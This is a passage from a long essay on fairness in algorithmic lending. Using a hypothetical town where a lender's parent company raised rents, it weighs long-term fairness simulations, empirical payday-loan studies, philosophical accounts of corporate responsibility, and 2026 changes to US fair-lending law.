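Something similar could happen in the town, and its fairness figures would improve. Suppose half of the refused applicants in each group give up and scores don't change. The next round then has 840 homeowners and 750 renters. Since most of the renters who leave would not have repaid, the renters' repayment rate rises from 50% to 60%. The lender approves 56% of the remaining renters and 71% of the remaining homeowners, so the adverse impact ratio rises from 74% to 78%. Equality of opportunity still holds at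 80%. Yet the number of renters with a loan has fallen from 500 to 420, and 50 of the renters who gave up would have repaid. An assessor should therefore track how many people apply each year as well as how the lender treats them.

Palit and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that long-term fairness depends on measuring outcomes such as wealth instead of decisions. One version of their program tried to raise the approval rate among reliable applicants in whichever group had the lower rate. It ended with an average wealth gap of 208, although its results varied enormously between runs. Two other versions aimed at outcomes. The one that tried to raise total wealth ended with a gap of 1,956, and the one that tried to raise the poorer group's wealth ended with a gap of 3,082. How the researchers wrote the goal into the program mattered at least as much as whether the goal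 concerned decisions or outcomes.

The simulator also makes lending safer for borrowers than it really is. Repaying a loan adds to a person's wealth, but defaulting takes nothing away. The version that closed the wealth gap gave almost everyone a loan at some point, and it is easier to recommend because the simulator leaves out borrowers' losses from default. In the experiments, each person's chance of default also stays fixed, so becoming wealthier doesn't make anyone more likely to repay.

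### When a fairer policy also helps the lender

Fairness usually looks like a cost to the lender, because it means approving people they would rather refuse. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask whether that cost remains once those people apply again with new scores.

A lender expects to lose only a little on a first loan to an applicant just below its break-even point. If she repays, her score goes up and she becomes a profitable customer. If she defaults, the lender can refuse her next time and lose nothing further. The lender may therefore do better over time by approving her.

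The researchers simulated 500,000 applicants using the 2003 credit data. Each repaid loan earned the lender one unit and each default cost it five. As in the model by Liu and colleagues, scores rose by 75 points after repayment and fell by 150 after default, but here they also fell by 50 after a refusal. The lender could give more or less weight to fairness, which meant lowering the refusal rate of the worse-off group. Below a certain weight, for every policy there was a fairer one that was better for the lender or the applicants and worse for neither. At that weight, the score threshold for Black applicants was about 580, down from 655 under pure profit-seeking, and the threshold for white applicants was unchanged.

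The result depends on how the lender pursues fairness. When the lender aimed to close the gap in refusal rates, it could also do so by refusing more white applicants. It then lost good customers, and it made the most money by ignoring fairness.

In this study, "better for applicants" refers only to refusals. A borrower who defaults and gets refused next time counts as no worse off than someone the lender refused both times, although the defaulter's score has fallen much further.

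Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender judged by accuracy can appear to gain because its borrowers are doing worse. Under this measure, refusing someone who would have repaid counted as a mistake. In an extreme test, repayment added nothing to a borrower's score and a default lowered it by 150 points. As the lender approved more Black applicants, many defaulted and their chances of repaying another loan fell. The lender's accuracy then improved because it could correctly refuse them. When the researchers counted only the money the lender made or lost on its loans, the improvement disappeared.

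Equality of opportunity has a similar weakness in the town, because renters who can no longer repay drop out of the calculation. If an algorithm's record improves, the assessor should check whether the applicants' finances have also improved.

### Learning about people the lender refused

Every projection so far assumes that someone knows how many refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender never learns. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, another 2026 paper by the same three researchers, shows how badly this can distort a test.

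Suppose the town's lender checks equality of opportunity using only the people it approved. Of those, 400 renters and 640 homeowners repaid. The approval rate among people who repaid is 100% in both groups, and it would be 100% no matter how many reliable renters the lender had refused. The researchers prove that a test of this kind always shows a gap of zero.

One proposal is to add a second model that predicts whether refused applicants would have repaid. Since this model learns only from approved applicants, it gives extra weight to those who resemble the refused ones. The lender also has an incentive to avoid separating the two groups too sharply, because that would leave the second model with little to learn from.

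They tested this in a simulated loan market where scores run from 1 to 10, rising one point after repayment and falling one point after default. Under four standard learning programs, three of them with fairness controls, approval rates for applicants who would repay ended up differing between groups by 30 to 41 percentage points. The new method reduced the gap to 3 points, but the lender made less money. Its funds grew from 1,000 units to an average of 1,246, compared with about 1,625 under the standard programs.

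The method requires the lender to approve some people it would normally refuse. If the town's lender approved 50 randomly chosen renters it had refused, about 10 would repay and 40 would default. The lender would learn something useful, but the defaults would hurt those 40 renters as well as the lender.

Old records are a safer source, but the rent increases would make them misleading. Valdrighi and colleagues assume that people with the same characteristics always have the same chance of repaying. A lender that learned from loans made before the increases would expect 70% of renters to repay, when only 50% now can.

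### What a default does to the borrower

The models differ most in their assumptions about defaults. The table below applies those assumptions to the town. In every row, one step on the ten-point scale equals 75 points and a repaid loan raises a borrower's score by 75. The last column shows what would happen to renters if the lender achieved demographic parity by approving another 180 of them at random.

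| Change after default | Change after refusal | Homeowners | Renters | Gap widens by | Gap widens by, rents left alone | Renters under demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −150 | 0 | +42 | +15 | 27 | 9 | −4 |
| −75 | 0 | +45 | +22.5 | 22.5 | 7.5 | +14 |
| 0 | 0 | +48 | +30 | 18 | 6 | +33 |
| −150 | −50 | +26 | −10 | 36 | 12 | −20 |

The first row uses the values from Liu and colleagues. In the second row, a default subtracts as many points as a repayment adds, as in the ten-point loan market. In the third, a default subtracts no points, as in Eutopia. The fourth adds the 50-point penalty for refusal from *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*.

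The lender's present policy raises the renters' mean score by 30 points or lowers it by 10, depending on the row. The extra loans under demographic parity leave renters better off than the present policy only if defaulting does not harm them. An assessor who used a single model could therefore conclude that the loans help renters or that they harm them, depending on the model.

In every row, the gap widens three times as much with the rent increases as without them. The size of the harm depends on the effect of a default, but the firm's share of the harm stays the same as long as the lender's error rates are equal for both groups.

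A penalty for refusal also changes who should get a loan. If refusal leaves a borrower's score unchanged, a loan raises the expected score of anyone with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. If refusal lowers the score by 50 points, anyone with more than a 44% chance of repaying has a higher expected score with the loan than without it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an unsuccessful application can lower a real credit score, but they consider the effect small compared with that of a default.

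### What happened to real borrowers

A few studies have measured how loans affect people who only just qualify. In *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt used records of nearly all payday loans made in the United Kingdom in 2012 and 2013. These loans are small, last a few weeks and cost about 500% a year on average. Each lender had a score threshold that applicants did not know, so people just above and just below it differed only in their chance of getting a loan. The researchers compared these two groups in a sample of 735,192 first-time applicants and found that scoring just above the threshold raised the chance of getting a payday loan within a week by 45 percentage points.

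In the first six months, the loans slightly reduced the share of debt that borrowers had in default on other kinds of credit. But six to twelve months after borrowing, they were 31 percentage points more likely to miss a payment on another debt than they would have been without the loan. Their credit scores also fell by 25.7 points on top of an average fall of about 32 points in the sample.

This result is hard to reconcile with a model in which a default doesn't harm the borrower. It also shows that the damage can spread to other debts, which none of the models includes. But the average can't confirm the figure of 150 points, because it covers borrowers who repaid as well as those who defaulted, and British scores use a different scale. The results may also be out of date, because the United Kingdom capped the price of payday loans in January 2015.

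People who got a payday loan made about 0.6 more applications for other credit over the next six months, an increase of about half, which supports an assumption in the Eutopia simulator. Gathergood and colleagues suggest that approval may have encouraged these borrowers to apply, though lenders may also have approached them with offers. In Eutopia, further applications lead to greater wealth, but many of these borrowers ended up with more debt than they could manage.

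In *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation*, Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2016) found that a loan can lower a borrower's credit score even if the borrower has done nothing wrong. They studied 51,355 first-time applicants at the shops of a British lender that charged more than 700% a year. Some loan officers were more lenient than others, and applicants were assigned to them largely by chance. Taking a loan reduced the average applicant's credit score by 4.7% within the same quarter, although repayment on their debts had not worsened. The loan apparently signaled financial trouble to other lenders. Borrowers then applied for more credit, but mainstream lenders did not lend them more.

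For applicants near this lender's minimum score, the researchers found no effect on credit scores or defaults, probably because those scores were already too low for another loan to matter. That conflicts with the finding that marginal payday borrowers got into difficulty. Gathergood and colleagues object to a later version of the study because the lender had only about 2.3% of the market. Some of the applicants it refused may have borrowed elsewhere, which would hide the effect of a loan.

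Both studies cast doubt on the models' assumption that repayment always earns points. The effect of repayment depends on the type of loan and on what credit agencies record. Liberman and colleagues note that their mechanism matters less in the United States, where payday lenders generally do not report to credit agencies. An assessor in the town would have to find out whether the lender reports its loans before choosing point values.

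Credit scores also leave out much of what a loan is for. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) reports a randomized trial of small digital loans in Nigeria. Automatic approval raised applicants' ratings of their own well-being by 0.281 standard deviations, and larger loans made little further difference. Someone who borrows to get through an emergency may be glad of the loan even if it later damages her credit record, so projected scores should not be treated as a measure of whether borrowers are better off.

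### Where the rents would enter

In all of these models, the lender affects people only by approving or refusing loans. Liu and colleagues allow outside influences on scores only if those influences leave the group's mean unchanged. The two papers by Valdrighi and colleagues hold the chance of repayment at a given score fixed, and the experiments in Eutopia hold each person's chance of default fixed. None of these models can represent a lender whose parent company makes applicants poorer between one loan and the next.

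The formula from Liu and colleagues needs only a small change. Let h stand for the firm's wider conduct, such as the rent it charges. The change in a group's mean score becomes

Σ π(x) × [τ(x) × Δ(x, h) + w(x, h)]

The first h is there because rent affects the chance of repayment. Two renters may both have a score of 650, but the one whose rent has just gone up by $150 a month is less likely to repay. The new term, w, is the change in score that the firm's conduct causes whether or not the person gets a loan. A tenant who misses a card payment because of her rent loses points even if she never applied to the lender.

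Past conduct also shapes π, the scores people start with. If earlier rent increases led to missed payments, the renters' scores were already lower before the first loan in the projection.

The town's figures include the effect of rents on repayment but leave out w. If the rent increases also cause 80 of the 500 refused renters to miss payments on other debts, and each loses 150 points, the renters' average gain falls by another 12 points, from 15 to 3. The gap with homeowners then widens by 39 points, and the rents account for 30 of them, or 77%. In that case, the earlier figure of two-thirds is too low because it excludes the effect on renters who were refused loans.

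Liu and colleagues offer a version of their model in which a refusal changes the applicant's score. Including the effect of the rents in that change would be a mistake, because the projection would then treat the damage as a result of refusing loans, and approving more loans would seem the obvious way to reduce it. The projection would also miss the harm to tenants who did get a loan.

Lending could also affect rents. If loans help tenants cover one rent increase, the parent company may find it easier to impose the next. The assessor could represent this by letting h depend on how much the lender lent in the previous round, though she would need evidence that the company sets rents this way.

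To see how the rents affect borrowers' position over time, she can run the projection twice with the same approval rule, once at the current rents and once at the rents the company would otherwise have charged. She can take the repayment rates for each run from the comparisons between towns and between tenants. She should repeat both runs with several values for the cost of a default and report how many people apply and default in each round, along with the average scores.

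## Deciding what a firm owes for a disadvantage it helped to cause

The assessor now has an estimate of how many renters cannot repay because of the parent company's rent increases, and a projection of how the loans widen the gap between renters and homeowners. To decide what the company owes, the assessor also needs an account of responsibility, because a firm can cause a loss without owing anything for it, as when a new bakery ruins an old one. The size of the wealth gap doesn't settle the question either, since a driver who dents a parked car owes for the repair however rich its owner is.

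### Liability for harm done

The most familiar account is the liability model, which Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, traces to legal reasoning. It holds a particular person or company responsible for a harm if they caused it, acted voluntarily and knew enough about the situation. Strict liability drops the requirement of fault, as when someone's property accidentally damages a neighbor's.

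The parent company set its rents voluntarily. A landlord that checks tenants' incomes before accepting them could have roughly guessed how many would lose the ability to repay a loan, though the company might say it could not have known there would be 200. Once it has read the assessor's estimate, it can no longer claim ignorance about the next increase.

The company's better defense is that it did nothing wrong. Young points out that liability treats a harm as a departure from conditions that everyone accepts as normal, and landlords normally raise rents. The company could therefore accept all of the assessor's figures and still deny owing anything. To answer this defense, the assessor has to examine whether the company broke a promise to its tenants, or charged them far more than its costs required because they had nowhere else to go. If higher costs justified part of the increases, the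 company might be responsible for 150 renters instead of 200.

Liability also works badly when several firms contribute to the same disadvantage. In the earlier example, a landlord and a utility company both raised prices, and either increase alone would have left the same 200 renters unable to repay. Each could therefore say that its own increase made no difference.

### Responsibility for changing a process

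Young developed her social connection model for harms where liability cannot be assigned to particular people or firms. Her main example is clothing made in sweatshops. A retailer such as J.C. Penney buys from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and each of them subcontracts. The factory owner blames the exporter's prices, the exporter blames the retailer, and the shopper knows of neither the factory nor the exporter. In Young's view, everyone whose actions contribute to such a process shares a responsibility to change it, even if nobody can trace a particular worker's injury to a particular purchase. This responsibility is forward-looking and carries no blame for the past, and people can meet it only by acting together.

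In her later work, Young grades responsibility by four considerations. Kasirzadeh explains them as power to change the process, privilege within it, interest in changing it, and collective ability, meaning access to organizations that can coordinate people. In Mandy's case, Kasirzadeh holds the Tech Giant, its employees and the algorithm's designers responsible. The same considerations apply to the town.

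| | Parent company | Lender | Lender's engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Sets the rents and owns the lender | Sets loan prices and approval rules, but not rents | Choose variables and metrics, within limits set by managers |
| Privilege | Collects the extra rent | Has money, data and legal staff | Have good salaries and technical knowledge |
| Interest | Gains from keeping rents high | Would approve 620 renters instead of 500 at the old rents | Have little at stake unless they rent in the town |
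| Collective ability | Can act alone or through landlords' associations | Can work with other lenders | Can organize at work or in professional bodies |

The lender has more reason than its parent company to want lower rents, so it could reasonably press the parent to reduce them. The engineers cannot change the rents, but they can tell their managers what the metric leaves out and object if the company advertises a passing result as social justice. The four considerations have no weights, so they do not determine how much an engineer with a high salary and little influence should risk by objecting.

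Renters have the greatest interest in change. Young accepts that victims share the responsibility, because they know their own situation best and can organize. Young means that a tenant with $100 left at the end of the month has a part to play in housing reform, without implying that the tenant is at fault, though it may sound harsh to call her responsible.

Young's model is too lenient on the parent company, which could satisfy it by joining a housing coalition and paying for research into planning rules while still charging the same rents. Young wanted to avoid blame partly because people who feel accused tend to get defensive and accuse somebody else. That makes sense for people who buy shirts, but the parent company can lower its own rents without waiting for anyone else to act.

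Young never meant the model to replace liability. She thought factory managers who break labor law should be punished, and that punishing them does not release the retailers from their share of responsibility. Her own housing example, a single mother called Sandy who faces homelessness, also differs from the town. *State Mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025) notes that Young thought no individual, company or law stood out as a major factor in Sandy's situation.

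### Injustice that someone could have avoided

The political theorist Maeve McKeown doubts that even Sandy's situation is so blameless. McKeown (2024), in *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice*, argues that Young paid too little attention to power. Social structures reward some choices and penalize others, but they do not force anyone's hand, and powerful agents have more room than others to act differently. McKeown distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice:

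- It is pure when nobody intended or could foresee it and nobody has the capacity to remedy it without changing the whole system.
- It is avoidable when the outcome is foreseeable and some agents could remedy it but fail to.
- It is deliberate when powerful agents keep the injustice going because they benefit from it.

Powerful agents bear moral responsibility, and may deserve blame, for the avoidable and deliberate kinds of structural injustice. McKeown classes housing deprivation as avoidable because landlords could charge less and evict fewer people, and governments could change the rules. Drawing on the sociologist Matthew Desmond's work on eviction, she cites a South Bronx program that gave families legal aid from 2005 to 2008 and prevented eviction in 86% of cases.

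The town's rent increases became avoidable, in this sense, as soon as the parent company could foresee their effects. They would become deliberate if the company campaigned against new housing so that its tenants could not leave. Cases in between are harder to classify, because a landlord usually wants the rent and accepts the tenant's poverty as a side effect, and it is unclear whether that counts as intending the poverty.

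McKeown's account explains why the parent company deserves blame for continuing, but it does not distinguish between taking $150 a month from a tenant and failing to give her $150. On this account, an agent can be responsible for an avoidable injustice because it has the capacity to remedy it, even without having helped to cause it. A rich bank that never owned a building in the town might have that capacity too.

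Liability does make that separation, so it fits a firm that is the main cause better than the other two accounts do, provided the assessor can show that the firm acted wrongfully. In the same collection as McKeown's chapter, Jude Browne suggests defining structural injustice by its untraceability. By that standard, a disadvantage that comes mostly from one landlord needs no special theory of responsibility. Young's model is still useful for what liability does not cover, such as the planning rules that kept tenants from moving somewhere cheaper.

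### Using the effects of an injustice against its victim

These accounts concern the rents. The loans raise the separate question of whether a lender may refuse someone or charge her more because she is less able to repay, when an injustice made her less able.

The legal scholar Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that a firm has a moral reason not to compound an injustice. By this she means that the firm takes the injustice or its immediate effects as its reason for acting, and that its action makes the harm worse or more lasting. Her clearest example is Amy, whose partner abuses her. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices accurately will charge Amy more, and the abuse then costs her money as well. Hellman also describes Darnell, whose salary is low because employers discriminated against him. A lender that refuses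 him because of his income compounds that discrimination. Using his credit history, health or marital status instead may do the same, since discrimination could have affected all of them.

Hellman separates two ways in which injustice gets into data. It can make the data inaccurate, as when prejudiced managers give women worse reviews than their work deserves, or it can have effects that the data record accurately. Suppose the parent company falsely reports tenants as late payers because they complained about repairs. Correcting those records would improve the lender's predictions. But if a tenant misses a card payment because her rent went up, the record is true, and the lender could perfect its model and still count the rent increase against her.

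The principle gives lenders a reason that other considerations can outweigh. Hellman accepts that it may matter only for applicants who fall just short of the usual standard. She also accepts that a lender rarely knows for certain why an applicant is a poor risk, but good evidence of injustice is enough, and the reason gets stronger as the evidence does. The town's assessor has better evidence than most because she has estimated how much of the gap came from the rents.

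### Eidelson's objection

In all of Hellman's examples, someone other than the decision-maker committed the first wrong. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, denies that decision-makers do anything distinctively wrong when they act on the effects of someone else's wrong. He thinks the examples seem troubling for other reasons. One is that we should avoid further burdening people who are already badly off through no fault of their own, which applies equally to victims of bad luck. Another is that an insurer that profits from domestic abuse may appear to find the abuse acceptable.

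That second concern weakens when the criterion would be useful even in a just world. Eidelson adapts an example of Hellman's, in which an entrepreneur opens a shop near a competitor who is struggling after a robbery. If the entrepreneur always opens wherever there is unmet demand, the robbery plays no part in the decision, and holding off would be an act of charity. Similarly, a lender that considers only whether applicants can repay is indifferent to what made them poor.

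Eidelson still objects to many accurate predictions because of their consequences. When disadvantage follows race or sex, it feeds stereotypes and cuts people off from opportunities, so decisions that reproduce the pattern do harm however it arose. Judging by consequences can also favor a policy with a larger racial gap in approvals. If a bank relaxed its mortgage criteria and many of the additional Black borrowers lost their homes, the original criteria might be better.

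Hellman replied that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions. Eidelson's own account does not fully cover the town, because renting is not a social identity in the way that race is. His concern about patterns would apply mainly if the renters were disproportionately from a disadvantaged racial group. His account also ignores history, so it gives the same answer for the flooded town as for the one where the lender's parent company raised the rents.

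### When the lender caused the first wrong

In a variant of the robbery example, the entrepreneur is the one who robbed the competitor. Nobody would call it charity if he waited for the victim to recover before opening next door. He can't claim that the robbery is irrelevant to his business plan, since he carried it out and stands to gain from both the stolen property and the weakened competition.

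The town's lender is in a similar position if the rent increases were wrongful. Its parent company reduced borrowers' ability to repay and then profits from loans priced to reflect that reduction, which weakens the lender's defense that it looks only at ability to repay. If the lender's managers had no say over rents, that is a reason not to blame them personally, but it does not excuse the parent company, which controls both businesses and takes their profits.

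So the reason against compounding seems stronger here, but perhaps not because of any special principle about compounding. If the robber returns the money, makes up the lost profits and then opens a shop nearby, it looks much more like ordinary competition. It was objectionable before mostly because he had not repaid what he owed. In the same way, a parent company that had fully compensated its tenants could let its lender price loans much as other lenders do. Until then, every refusal based on the rent increases adds to a loss that the company should already have compensated.

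This still does not mean that the lender should approve everyone who cannot repay because of the rents. Hellman's examples involve things that benefit the recipient, such as a job or cheaper insurance, but a loan can make the original harm worse if the borrower defaults.

### Evidence that depends on injustice

Loi and colleagues' counterfactual test is whether evidence would still be informative without the injustice. This gives a more precise way to examine the lender's data. They propose the test partly because they think Hellman's principle covers too much. The principle would condemn using either the crime records or the camera footage in their policing example, since both uses send more police to people who have already suffered injustice.

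To apply the test, an assessor identifies what makes a piece of evidence informative and asks whether that depends on an injustice. Loi and colleagues think zip codes would probably stop predicting creditworthiness if there were no residential segregation, so they fail the test.

In the town, rental status partly fails the test, but spare income passes, because a tenant with $100 left each month could not make a $109 loan payment even in a just society, regardless of who raised her rent. Loi and colleagues discuss a similar medical case, in which a drug works less well for patients with diabetes. Injustice may have caused some of the diabetes, but the drug would work no better for those patients in a just society. They contrast this with patients who do badly because unstable housing makes them miss appointments. A hospital can help those patients get to appointments instead of denying them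 the drug.

The tenant's case partly resembles both. Her lack of money is real, and adjusting the model won't make the loan affordable. Unlike diabetes, though, it would shrink immediately if her landlord charged less. Passing the test therefore shows that spare income is sound evidence, but it doesn't settle what the lender's owner should do about her lack of money.

Loi and colleagues add that failing the test can be a reason to use evidence to help the people it describes. If injustice explains why a neighborhood has more diabetes, that strengthens the case for using the data to direct preventive care there. Similarly, the parent company could use the lender's records to find tenants who are struggling because of its rent increases, if the tenants agreed to that use.

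### The case for leaving justice to governments

Many lenders would reject most of this. In 2023 and 2024, a researcher interviewed 25 people for a study, mostly executives, data scientists and investors connected to companies that use machine learning to lend through phone apps in low- and middle-income countries. One of them, an American chief executive called John in the study, had studied philosophy and cared about widening access to credit. He knew that women in his markets received fewer and smaller loans than men, but he was frustrated with "social justice warriors" who, as he saw it, wanted lenders to distribute loans equally and take responsibility for remedying economic injustice.

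John reasoned that women in those countries have less money on average, so a lower credit score can be accurate even though it reflects inequality. Lending to people who cannot repay would hurt them, which makes credit a poor tool for correcting inequality. None of the other interviewees argued for equal approval rates either, and they generally did not think it was their job to correct society's inequalities.

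This view has considerable merit. A lender that ignores risk still expects to be repaid. In the town, equal approval rates would mean about 144 more defaults among renters. A government can help a poor household without putting it in debt, by providing cash, a housing subsidy or protection from eviction.

Governments also have the authority to decide who has suffered an injustice and who should pay for it. A lender that took on that job would need to investigate its applicants' histories, and voters could not remove it if it judged badly. The money would come from other customers, many of whom did nothing wrong. If the town's lender charged everybody the same rate, it would have to charge about 19% to earn 5% overall. Homeowners would then pay 19% instead of 12% because of something their neighbors' landlord did.

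A competitor could also draw away the homeowners by offering them 12%, leaving the first lender with only renters. If 80% of those renters repaid at 19%, the lender would collect $476,000 on the $500,000 it had lent. Hellman recognizes this problem in Amy's case, where an insurer that acted well alone would lose customers to the others. Several people in the interview study said investors' growth targets shaped which customers their companies pursued. Many of the companies were struggling to become profitable, and a firm in that position may fail before it can help anyone.

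### What the argument leaves out

These are good reasons for a lender not to ignore risk. They are a much weaker defense of the parent company, because lowering the rent doesn't require anyone to ignore risk. If the company had left rents alone, 560 of 620 approved renters would have repaid, and the lender could have earned its 5% by charging them about 16% instead of 31%. Both prices accurately reflect the risk, but the difference between them comes from the landlord's decision to raise rents.

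The argument from competition does not apply to rents either. A lender that charges risky borrowers too little attracts more of them and loses its safest customers, whereas a landlord that charges less keeps its tenants and earns less from them. If the 200 renters each pay $150 a month more, as the tenant in the earlier budget does, the company collects an extra $360,000 a year from them alone. Losing this extra income would hurt its shareholders, but it is different from going out of business.

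Competition gives lenders a reason to want common rules. Hellman suggests that a law may be needed to keep competitors from undercutting insurers who treat abused women fairly, and she cites a count of 42 US states that restrict at least some forms of insurance discrimination against them. Young notes the same argument for labor standards, which protect decent employers from competitors who treat workers worse. It is therefore hard for a lender to justify inaction by citing competition while also lobbying against a rule that would bind every lender.

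The argument for leaving injustice to governments rather than lenders is most convincing when nobody in particular caused the injustice, or when those who did are dead or bankrupt. We do not usually say that a factory may keep polluting a river because environmental protection is the government's job. Asking the parent company to compensate its own tenants for their losses is a much smaller demand than asking it to remedy economic injustice in general, though governments may still have to force it to pay.

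Lenders may also base interest rates on how much a borrower is willing to pay, not only on risk. On one Chinese lending platform, the introduction of machine learning raised women's interest rates because they were less sensitive to price, even though they were no riskier. An accurate model does not prevent this kind of pricing, which has nothing to do with protecting borrowers from debts they cannot repay.

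John's position remains reasonable in his case, because nothing in the interviews suggests that his company had lowered women's wages. The same argument becomes a problem when a firm that caused its applicants' poverty uses it.

### Four positions a firm may be in

A firm that wrongfully caused most of a disadvantage should stop the conduct and repair the harm before it claims credit for fair lending. It owes this to everyone it harmed, whether or not they ever applied to its lender. In the town, they include the renters who can still repay a loan but spent their savings on rent. Whether 150 or 250 people were left unable to repay affects how much the company owes, but uncertainty about the number is no reason to delay stopping. In the meantime, the lender should give borderline renters the benefit of the doubt wherever a loan is likely to help them.

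If the assessor concludes that the increases were not wrongful, the claim to compensation is much weaker. The company would still have the most power to change the situation. Under McKeown's account, it could also deserve blame if it foresaw the hardship and could easily have prevented it.

Suppose the firm is one of many employers whose well-paid staff pushed up rents, and its share of the increase comes to $50 a month on a $4,000 apartment. Tenants could hardly sue hundreds of companies separately, and rents might not noticeably fall if one company left. Young's model works best in this kind of case. The firm should join the others in paying for a remedy and supporting the rules that would make it possible. Its contribution should be roughly proportional to its share, and greater if it has more influence. It remains liable for anything it did alone, such as misleading its tenants. If two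 firms each did enough to cause the whole harm, like the landlord and the utility, neither should avoid responsibility by pointing to the other's role. Splitting the cost equally is a reasonable starting point.

Hellman mentions a duty to rectify injustices from which one has benefited, as well as those for which one is responsible, so a firm that only benefited may still owe something. It should first find out whether it did benefit. An independent lender in the town would probably have lost out, since at $1,000 a loan and a 5% return it would earn $25,000 from 500 renters instead of $31,000 from 620. A lender that specializes in emergency loans might gain, because more tenants would be short of cash. It would not owe the tenants their lost rent, but it has good reason to give up the extra profit, for instance by lowering its charges, and it should not oppose measures that would reduce the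 need for its loans.

A bystander, meaning a lender that neither caused the disadvantage nor gained from it, may price risk and refuse loans that would probably fail. If an applicant's poor record stems from injustice, Hellman's principle still gives the lender some reason to be lenient in a close case. If it stems from a flood, that reason might not apply, though Hellman leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding misfortune. Under Young's model, a firm that takes no part in the process has no responsibility for it. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* disputes this, arguing that participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of responsibility. A large bank that could cheaply delay repayments for flooded borrowers has a reason to do so even though it did not cause the flood. A small credit union with little money to spare has less reason, and it can offer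 fair loans at present rents with nothing to make up for.

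## What the law makes a lender examine

A company is unlikely to repair harm that nobody is required to look for. Most lending laws cover only the loan decision, but a few cover part of the firm's wider conduct. Those laws could apply when the rents a parent company charges affect people who seek loans from its lending business.

### Credit discrimination in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants in "any aspect of a credit transaction". The forbidden grounds include race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. The CFPB applies the Act through Regulation B (*12 CFR Part 1002*), which lists what counts as part of a credit transaction, including applications, standards of creditworthiness, refusals and debt collection. A rent increase is not on the list, even when the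 landlord owns the lender. Renting is not a forbidden ground either, so the town's lender could openly prefer homeowners, as long as that was not a way of preferring one race.

For nearly fifty years, Regulation B also recognized disparate impact, which made a lender liable for a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group and had no legitimate justification, without proof of intent to discriminate. This "effects test" is a large part of why lenders calculate adverse impact ratios.

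In April 2026, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* removed the effects test and added a statement that the Act does not recognize it. The change followed a 2025 executive order in which President Trump called for an end to disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB's main argument is that the credit statute does not refer to the consequences of an action, unlike the employment and housing laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims. It also worries that lenders afraid of liability will consider race, which the Act forbids, to even out their results.

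Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Critics could cite a 1976 Senate report that described courts and agencies as "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The Supreme Court has never decided the question for credit.

The new rule took effect on July 21. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations had sued in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and the last brief is due on January 12, 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a second lawsuit, which the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed on October 29. For now, Regulation B covers only intentional discrimination. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that this still includes deliberately using a neutral criterion as a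 stand-in for race.

A win for the challengers would do very little for the town's renters. Suppose all the renters belonged to one racial group and all the homeowners to another. Under the old test, the lender's ratio of 74% could have started a case. The lender would have answered that its model serves a legitimate purpose, predicting repayment, and the plaintiffs could then have proposed another model that served that purpose with a smaller gap. They could not have proposed lower rents, because the effects test applies to a lender's criteria and not to the reasons applicants fail them. So nobody would have had to explain why the ratio was 74% instead of the 91% it would have been without the rent increases.

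The Act does make some room for applicants' circumstances by letting lenders run special purpose credit programs for people who would otherwise be refused or offered worse terms. The new rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) is also putting pressure on such programs by investigating Wells Fargo's efforts to expand homeownership among households of color. In November, the California Attorney General's Office announced that a coalition of states had written to the bank to oppose the investigation (*Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices*, 2026).

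These limits would not stop the town's lender from helping tenants. Renting is not a protected characteristic, so the lender would not need an exemption from the Act to offer easier terms to people whose rent had gone up.

### Housing discrimination and distant losses

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers both rentals and home loans, so it could apply to both of the firm's businesses. But it forbids discrimination, and a landlord that raises every tenant's rent by the same percentage has not singled anyone out. An unsecured $1,000 loan to cover rent would probably not count as a home loan under the Act.

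Tenants might still argue that the increases fell mainly on a protected group and had no good justification. The Supreme Court accepted such disparate-impact claims under this Act in 2015. In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to remove its regulations on these claims and leave the courts to interpret disparate-impact liability. The proposal was not final as of August, and finalizing it would not undo the Supreme Court's decision. But tenants making this claim would be challenging only the rents, not the loans.

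In a supplementary notice in August, HUD (2026) proposed dropping another rule, which requires organizations that receive HUD money to take "affirmative action to overcome the effects of prior discrimination" if they themselves discriminated. The rule comes unusually close to the kind of assessment Kasirzadeh wants, because what an organization must do today depends on how it treated people in the past. It covers only race, color and national origin. HUD argues that the rule encourages illegal racial preferences because it does not require a remedy to be narrowly tailored to the past wrong.

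Courts limit which losses a lender must pay for when it breaks the Fair Housing Act. Miami sued Bank of America and Wells Fargo, alleging that they had targeted Black and Latino residents with predatory mortgages and that the resulting foreclosures had cut the city's property tax revenue and raised its spending on police and fire services. In *Bank of Am. Corp. v. City of Miami* (2017), the US Supreme Court agreed that the city could sue, but held that it had to show more than a foreseeable loss. The loss must have "some direct relation" to the misconduct, and courts generally do not go beyond the first step in the chain of causation. The Court left lower courts to work out exactly where the limit lies.

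An appeals court then let Miami's claim for lost taxes continue, according to Midpage, but the US Supreme Court's *Bank of Am. Corp. v. City of Miami* (2020) set aside that judgment because the dispute had become moot. Oakland brought a similar case against Wells Fargo. According to Justia's *City of Oakland v. Wells Fargo & Co* (2021), the city claimed that discriminatory loans led to defaults and then foreclosures, which lowered property values and, in turn, tax revenue. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, found those losses too remote and rejected all of the city's claims in *City of Oakland v. Wells Fargo & Co* (2021).

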